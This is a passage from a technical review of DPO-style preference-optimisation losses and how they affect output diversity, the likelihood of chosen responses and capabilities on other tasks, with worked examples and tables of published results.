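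Slocum and colleagues' own remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate coefficients. The objective becomes the reward plus αH(π) minus βH(π, π_ref), and the same derivation as for DPO leads to the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

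When α = β, this is ordinary DPO. In general, the optimal policy's odds between two answers are the raters' preference odds to the power 1/α, multiplied by the reference model's odds to the power β/α. For the two equally likely answers that raters prefer 60 to 40, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 give a split of 88 to 12, compared with 98 to 2 under ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. At α = 1 the split is 60 to 40, which matches the raters.

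The change affects training from the first step. In DPO every margin starts at zero, but here it starts at (α − β) times the reference model's log-probability gap, which is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, if the chosen response's log-probability is 30 lower than the rejected one's, the margin is −3 and the pair gets a gradient weight of 0.95. If it is 30 higher, the weight is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on chosen responses that the reference model rarely produces. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, so long chosen responses may also get extra weight.

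The ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole responses, whereas ordinary temperature applies to each token separately and can change which response is most likely. For example, a model might have five possible responses. Four begin with the same token, which has a probability of 0.9, and then continue in four equally likely ways, so each has a probability of 0.225. The fifth begins with another token and has a probability of 0.1. At an ordinary temperature of 2, the shared token's probability drops to 0.75, so the four responses have a probability of 0.19 each and the fifth goes from least likely to most likely, at 0.25. At a whole-response temperature of 2, the four have 0.21 each and the fifth has 0.14, so the order stays the same.

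Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO and with their own loss. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. In all nine pairings, their loss gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature, and in six it also beat sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens. On multiple-choice questions, the model trained with their loss gave probabilities that matched its accuracy more closely than the DPO model's did.

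The researchers trained another Mistral model on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 solutions to each of a set of maths problems, counting a problem as solved if any solution was correct. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and higher temperatures of either kind did worse when only one sample was drawn. On hard GSM8K problems, the new method did 10% better than DPO with all 128 samples, and matched DPO's 128-sample result with only 84. This gain is useful only if there is some way to recognise the correct solution among the samples.

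Very large values of α also reduce quality in general. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the cause is noise in the labels, which stronger amplification would suppress. The exponent on the reference odds suggests another reason. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, a clumsy response that is a million times less likely than a good one under the reference model becomes only about four times less likely under the trained policy, unless the preference data train the policy to avoid it.

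An earlier approach replaced the KL penalty with another divergence. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) found that the usual penalty typically gave the best alignment with preferences but reduced variety, and that other divergences gave up some alignment for more variety. According to Skobelev and colleagues, later theory shows that with common rewards, the optimal model can concentrate on a narrow set of outputs under other forms of the KL penalty too. Changing the divergence alone therefore doesn't guarantee variety.

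### Rewarding rare but good responses

Other methods leave the KL penalty alone and change which responses the policy is trained to prefer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), or DivPO, normally starts from several responses to a prompt. Ordinary pair selection chooses the highest-scoring one, whereas DivPO, as *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, keeps responses that are both high in quality and rare. The loss then makes these responses more likely.

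In online training, the new pairs become more alike as the policy's outputs do, so the next round of training narrows the policy further. DivPO's developers trained Llama 3.1 8B on fixed pairs and online, and report that the method worked in both settings. DivPO can lower quality because the response it selects as chosen is often not the best one available. How much it does so depends on how good a response must be to qualify.

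Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, address a different gap. DPO compares successes with failures, and these comparisons don't specify how the policy should divide its probability among several successes. They study tasks in which a model takes a series of actions, such as finding a product in an online shop. They return to an intermediate point in a successful attempt, have a much larger model try other actions from there, and record which attempts succeed.

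For pairs of a success and a failure, their loss is the same as DPO's. For two successes, it sets a finite target for the policy's odds of one action over the other. This target is the reference model's odds raised to a power between 0 and 1, by default 0.5. If the reference model's odds are 4 to 1, the policy should learn odds of 2 to 1. A power of 1 would keep the reference model's odds, as Moya and colleagues' ties do on average. A power of 0 would make all successful actions equally likely.

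Qwen3-1.7B was trained on two game environments and a simulated shop, with every method applied to the same data. The third column of the table gives the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the total number of attempts. The last column gives that figure divided by the success rate, as a rough measure of variety per success.

| Training | Success rate | Distinct successful strategies per attempt | Per success |
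|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DivPO's selection rule, two versions | 0.67 and 0.69 | 0.32 and 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Direct Diversity Optimization has the highest score for distinct strategies, but its advantage over SFT comes from succeeding more often. Per success, it has about as much variety as the SFT model, while DPO has clearly less. The method is therefore better described as avoiding DPO's loss of variety than as creating new variety. The strategies it retains are useful. When the researchers replaced one action in a successful attempt, the model still reached its goal 75% of the time, compared with 70% for DPO.

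DivPO's selection rule gave nearly the same results as DPO here, but this is a weak test of the original method because Ko and colleagues had to adapt it to actions that either succeed or fail, with no finer measure of quality.

Ko and colleagues found no loss of quality from their method. However, collecting the data for it takes a large expert model (122 billion parameters in the main experiments) and an environment that can return to an earlier state, which a simulated shop allows but many real tasks don't. Raising the temperature was also a better alternative than they suggest. For the DPO model, going from 0.6 to 1.5 increased distinct strategies per attempt from 0.31 to 0.39 and lowered the success rate only from 0.68 to 0.67. A high temperature evidently harms short actions much less than it harms stories.

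## Changes to the loss that protect the chosen response

Most proposed repairs for likelihood displacement change the DPO loss so that a joint fall in both likelihoods carries a cost.

### Adding an SFT term

The simplest repair keeps training on the chosen response directly, as SFT does, while DPO compares the pair. Pang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, and the developers of Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 also use it. The loss is

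$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

where α sets the strength of the SFT term. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) call the combination regularised preference optimisation. They interpret the SFT loss as an implicit adversarial regulariser that reduces overoptimisation.

The extra term relaxes the gradient condition from the section on training steps. With g_w and g_l again the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and c = βσ(−m), the chosen response changes by

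$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\,\big((c+\alpha)\|g_w\|^2-c\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

At β = 0.1, c is 0.05 when training starts. Under plain DPO, the chosen response becomes less likely if the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖². With α = 1, this happens only if the inner product exceeds 21‖g_w‖². The protection grows during training because α stays the same while c falls, reaching 0.0018 when the margin is 4.

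But a strong SFT term can outweigh the preference term. In the earlier example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), plain DPO lowers the likelihood of both responses. If α is between 0.05 and 0.1, the chosen response becomes more likely and the gap between the two log-probabilities still widens. At α = 1, the rejected response gains almost twice as much log-probability as the chosen one, so the gap shrinks.

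Cho and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they plotted the loss for a chosen response with a reference probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1. At α = 0.01 and 0.1, the loss behaved much like DPO's. It behaved well at α = 1, but at α = 10 it drew the policy far from the reference model. In their 100-epoch run on a small part of UltraFeedback, even α = 1 was too strong. The SFT term drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 100%, and the KL divergence from the reference model became large. That policy showed no likelihood displacement, but it had nearly memorised its training responses.

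### A penalty for falling below the reference model

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues (2024), intervenes only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. If r_w is the chosen response's implicit reward, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m-\lambda\max(0,\,-r_w)\big)$$

When r_w is positive, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. When r_w is negative, the chosen response's gradient gets 1 + λ times as much weight as the rejected response's gradient. A step on the pair then lowers the chosen response's likelihood only if the inner product of the two gradients exceeds (1 + λ)‖g_w‖².

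Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive's penalty doesn't change where the loss is lowest. The penalty is finite for any fixed probability of the chosen response, whereas the margin grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. On a toy task with four prompts and four responses to each, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen responses' probabilities from falling. But for one prompt it left the chosen response's probability almost unchanged, and it failed to suppress some responses outside the data. In the language-model run, it kept the policy much closer to the reference model than the SFT term did.

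A related approach fixes the scale of the implicit reward. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observe that DPO can preserve the order of two responses while lowering the likelihood of both. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, their method, Cal-DPO, calibrates the implicit reward to keep the chosen response's reward from declining.

An absolute scale helps a loss distinguish pairs that have the same margin. Suppose a loss adds squared penalties that pull the chosen log-ratio towards +1 and the rejected one towards −1. A pair at +1 and −1 has no penalty, a pair at +3 and +1 has a penalty of 8, and a pair at −4 and −6 has a penalty of 50. All three have a margin of 2, so DPO gives them the same loss, as does IPO, which sets a target only for the margin.

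### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

If both log-ratios fall by the same amount, the difference in this formula now shrinks and the loss rises. The step on a pair moves the parameters in the direction g_w − f·g_l, so a smaller f protects the chosen response but widens the gap more slowly. With the two gradients from above, the changes are:

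| f | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −1.75 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

Yang and colleagues prove this trade-off for a single training step. Compared with a DPO step, a step on their loss adds an amount proportional to (1 − f)⟨g_w, g_l⟩ to the chosen response's log-probability, and an amount proportional to (1 − f)(⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²) to a smoothed measure of how often the margin is positive. The proof assumes that both losses give the pair the same weight, which is exactly true only at the start of training.

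They checked the signs of these two quantities on the UltraFeedback test set, using a Llama 3 8B model after SFT. The first was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so for most pairs a smaller f should raise the likelihood of the chosen response and reduce the margin. DPO lowers the chosen response's likelihood only if the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖², not just zero, so this may happen in fewer than 71.4% of pairs.

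Values of f above 1 reverse the protection, because the loss then falls when both responses become less likely together. Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

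Even if the policy never writes the rejected response, the mixture still assigns that response (1 − λ) times its reference probability. At λ = 0.5, suppressing the rejected response can therefore add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the log-ratio gap. Any further increase in the gap has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response.

This also limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the chosen log-ratio can't fall below log(1 − λ), so at λ = 0.5 the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability. Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with one pair. In ordinary training, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the limit doesn't hold for every chosen response.

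Bounded-DPO's gradient contains g_w − q·g_l, where q is the share of the mixture that comes from the policy. At λ = 0.5, q starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.007 once the rejected response's log-ratio reaches −5. A 200-token response reaches that point when its tokens lose an average of only 0.025 each in log-probability. q works much like the gate in Gradient-Gated DPO, except that it shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely relative to the reference model, however likely the response still is. Once q is small, Bounded-DPO mostly trains on the chosen response. With a single pair, its only optimum gives the chosen response a probability of 1, which is complete policy collapse.

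The next table shows these losses for the three cases from the start of the report that DPO can't distinguish. Every loss starts at 0.693, and the SFT row includes only the change in the SFT loss from its starting value.

| Loss at β = 0.1 | Log-ratios +1 and −1 | +3 and +1 | −4 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| DPO with an SFT term, α = 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.298 | 0.998 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 1.953 |
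| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 0.609 | 0.587 | 0.668 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.581 | 0.872 |

All four changes give the highest loss of the three cases to the one where both responses become less likely. Under DPO-Shift with f = 0.75, the loss in that case is still below its starting value, so the change discourages a fall in both likelihoods but does not rule it out.

MaPPO, from Lan's dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, reweights the rejected response using prior knowledge of the rewards. In Lan's example, two good responses have rewards of 0.95 and 0.91, but DPO treats one as right and the other as wrong. Lan reports consistent improvements on three chat benchmarks.

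### Changing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived. Many divergences can be written as the average of f(t) over the reference model's responses, where f is some function and t is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. In the resulting loss, the implicit reward is β times the slope of f at t, plus a constant that cancels between the two responses in a pair.

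Earlier work required f to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues show that this isn't necessary. For functions whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. To resist displacement, they also require f to have its minimum at t = 1 or above, for the reason given by their lemmas. They choose f(t) = ½(log t)², which meets both conditions and isn't convex. The implicit reward becomes

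$$\frac{\beta}{t}\,\log t$$

This loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with an adaptive β, because each response's effective β is β divided by that response's t. If the chosen response becomes half as likely as it was under the reference model, its effective β doubles. Pipano and colleagues argue that this strengthens the pull back towards the reference model when the chosen response's likelihood is falling.

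However, the rejected response also has an adaptive β, so SquaredPO's loss can be low even when both responses become less likely. For log-ratios of −4 and −6 at β = 0.1, the margin is about 220 and the loss is practically zero, lower than in either of the other two cases. The loss limits displacement mainly because its gradient vanishes after the log-ratios move a small amount. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, log-ratios of −4 and −5 give a margin of 5.2. DPO would need a log-ratio gap of more than 500 to reach the same margin.

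SquaredPO caused much less displacement than DPO in the four-epoch runs with Llama 3 8B on TL;DR. After one epoch, it had lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses less than DPO had, and the most extreme falls were absent. Of the chosen responses that fell in the first epoch, only 4.21% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 99.63% for DPO. A small rise in any one of those three epochs was enough to exclude a response from the 4.21%, so the other 95.79% may not have recovered fully.

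| Epochs | Win rate against the reference model, SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline seen with DPO, but after four epochs its summaries were still hardly better than those of the starting model. After one epoch, it scored almost the same as DPO on two chat benchmarks, with 29.2% compared with 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and 7.924 compared with 7.925 on MT-Bench.

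Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so better results may be possible. But the same β restrains the policy much more under SquaredPO, so some of the method's advantage in long runs may come from the policy changing less.

### Mathematics, where few answers are correct

Keeping the chosen response likely should matter most in mathematics. If Razin and colleagues are right that shifting probability away from a correct solution is almost always harmful there, these changes to the loss should raise accuracy. Cho and colleagues compared three of them with DPO, using Qwen2.5 models. They tested instruction following on IFEval after training on UltraFeedback, and maths on GSM8K after training on UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset.

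| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The SFT term helped with instructions but not with mathematics, the opposite of what one would expect if displacement were the main problem. Bounded-DPO scored highest in every column, but it beat DPO on GSM8K by 33 problems out of 1,319, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. Each GSM8K score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, not counting variation between training runs, so these scores can't establish a ranking.

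### Twenty variants on the same data

Li (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model with 20 losses, including DPO, and using five random seeds for each. All runs used the same code, optimiser and data, which were preference pairs the model had generated on GSM8K's training problems.

Testing 19 alternatives at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive on average if none of them differed from DPO. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the 19 tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0026. By this standard, no variant beat DPO, and only SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model, did significantly worse.

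| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| ORPO, which combines an SFT term with a preference term | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | +2.4 | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Li's comparison rules out large gains from changing the loss more convincingly than moderate ones, so it doesn't fully support Li's conclusion that the gains are negligible. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With five seeds per loss, a variant as consistent as ORPO would have needed to beat DPO by roughly 6 points to pass the corrected significance threshold. Without the correction, a 95% confidence interval for ORPO's advantage over DPO runs from about 1 to 7 points.

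ORPO, DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO all protect the chosen response, and all three scored above DPO. The protection may not be the reason, because IPO and KTO also beat DPO without adding a term to keep chosen responses likely. In Li's main comparison, which covered fewer methods, IPO reached 52.2% and KTO 51.2%, compared with 49.1% for DPO. GSM8K accuracy alone also doesn't show in which runs displacement occurred.

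SimPO's poor result may partly reflect its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5 for SimPO. Because SimPO averages over tokens, the chosen response reaches that target only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected response's, which makes its typical token about 150 times as likely. Training is unlikely to get close to this, so the gradient weight hardly decreases.

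The ranking also changed with model size. Li tested a smaller set of methods on larger models, using low-rank adaptation for the 7B model:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SFT, which only raises the likelihood of correct solutions, beat DPO on the smaller model but barely helped the larger one. A ranking of 20 losses at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore not hold for larger models.

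Part of the reversal comes from answer format, because the scores in the table only count answers given in an exact form. According to Li, SimPO's score for the 7B model was 4.9 points higher under this strict rule than under a more flexible one, while SFT lost 3.9 points because of badly formatted answers. Under the flexible rule, SimPO would score about 81% and SFT about 80%, so most of the 9.4-point difference between them isn't a difference in mathematical ability.

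The choice of method also mattered much less outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and by 0.47 points on three tests of general reasoning.

### Open-ended chat, where many answers are good

In chat, a policy can become less likely to give one good answer and more likely to give others. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is worth keeping the chosen response likely in this setting. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with a term that keeps the chosen response above its reference likelihood. They tried six values of each method's main hyperparameter. During training, they recorded the average log-likelihood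 per token of chosen responses in a validation set. They then used a reward model to compare the policies' answers to 433 varied prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

Answers weren't consistently better when the chosen responses were more likely, or when the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses was larger. The best checkpoints didn't always combine a high chosen likelihood with a low rejected one. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps accompanied a decline in quality after about 1,000 steps. A curve with a single bend fitted the relation between chosen likelihood and win probability better than a straight line did, reducing the typical error by about a quarter for both model sizes.

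Shi and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Policies with a higher chosen likelihood recalled facts better in question-answering tests, while a slightly lower likelihood made outputs more varied and helped with new prompts. Answer length is unlikely to explain the pattern, since it had no obvious relation to chosen likelihood. But these are correlations across checkpoints that also differ in training time, method and hyperparameters, and a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as a line. Using a reward model as the only judge may also favour surface features.

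Shi and colleagues also propose two warning signs that don't need a judge. Both use the ten most likely next tokens along the chosen response. The first sign is a fall in the entropy over these tokens after an initial rise. The entropy normally rises at first as the chosen response becomes less likely, because the probabilities of the alternatives get closer to those of its tokens. If it then starts to fall, other tokens have become more likely than those in the chosen response and the gap is growing, much as the squeezing effect would predict. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes random or confused text more likely, including sudden switches between languages. In their experiments, both signs indicated declining performance.

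The DPO-Shift experiments provide a more direct test, because Yang and colleagues varied f and kept the rest of the setup the same. A smaller f gave the chosen responses higher likelihoods. The table shows MT-Bench scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, after training on UltraFeedback:

| f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.6 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
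| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

The settings that protected the chosen responses most had the lowest scores for both models. With Llama, a mild reduction of f to 0.8 or 0.9 beat DPO by about 0.2 points. With Qwen, no fixed value of f beat DPO. Llama's score dropped by 0.3 between f = 0.9 and f = 0.95, which suggests that differences of 0.2 are within the noise of a benchmark with 80 conversations. Some schedules that changed f gradually between 0.95 and 1 did slightly better than DPO for both models, but the best of 16 settings will usually appear to beat DPO even if none is really better.

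Yang and colleagues also report two results that favour their method more clearly. On the chosen responses in the test set, Llama had a perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) of 4.5 with DPO-Shift at f = 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO. The lower perplexity confirms that the method protects the chosen responses, but it doesn't measure the quality of the model's own answers. They also had Llama 3.3 70B compare the two models' answers, and DPO-Shift consistently won when f was close to 1. The judge received the reference answer from the dataset and had instructions to consider how close each answer came to it. This favours a policy that stays near the chosen responses, even if another answer is just as good.

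### Stable chosen responses and lost capabilities

A policy can also get worse at other tasks even when the likelihood of the chosen responses does not fall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* documents this for Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a common recipe of length-normalised DPO at β = 0.5, an SFT term with a weight of 0.5, and low-rank adaptation of 8 of the model's 32 layers. The 647 preference pairs came from work with company filings. In 447 of them, a long analytical answer was preferred to a shortened version without the numbers, dates and section references. In the other 200, a correct tool call was preferred to one with the wrong tool name.

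The SFT term seems to have protected the chosen responses. By the end of training, their average implicit reward had moved by only 0.05, while the average margin was about 7. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. Their typical token had become about a million times less likely than under the reference model.

The study then tested three tasks with short, exact answers, using 160 questions for each and eight training runs:

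| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in log-probability per token of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a company, section and date | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call in JSON, a structured data format | 98.75% | 95.23% | −1.04 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −1.47 |

The drops were 0.55, 3.52 and 30.16 points. Only the first task passed the study's test for equivalence within 5 points. Correct answers became less likely in all three tasks, although the chosen responses in the training data had not. An SFT term directly protects only the responses it trains on, and the sorting task had no examples in the preference data.

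On that task, the model first invented categories such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These invalid labels peaked at 20% of answers when the margin reached 3, then fell to 11%. The share of valid but wrong categories rose throughout training, from 15% early on to 26% at the end. Yuan, who ran the study, suggests that performance falls more on tasks whose format clashes with the dominant style of the preference data. Here the task required a bare category label, while the preference data favoured 200-word analyses. The study covered only three tasks, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

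The study has no run without the SFT term, so it doesn't show that DPO's push against rejected responses caused the damage. The SFT term could also have caused it. On a pair with a margin of 7, the SFT term's weight is about 1,000 times that of the preference loss, and it continues to train the model on mostly long answers when the preference loss has almost no effect. A control run trained only on the chosen responses would help to separate the two effects.

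The scoring method also had a large effect. When the margin reached 3, accuracy on the extraction task was only 62% under a strict comparison with the expected text. Most of the apparent errors were harmless differences, such as "1" in place of "Item 1", and accuracy was 99% once the scorer treated these as equal. The drop on the sorting task was not harmless, because a program that accepts only five labels can't use an invented one.
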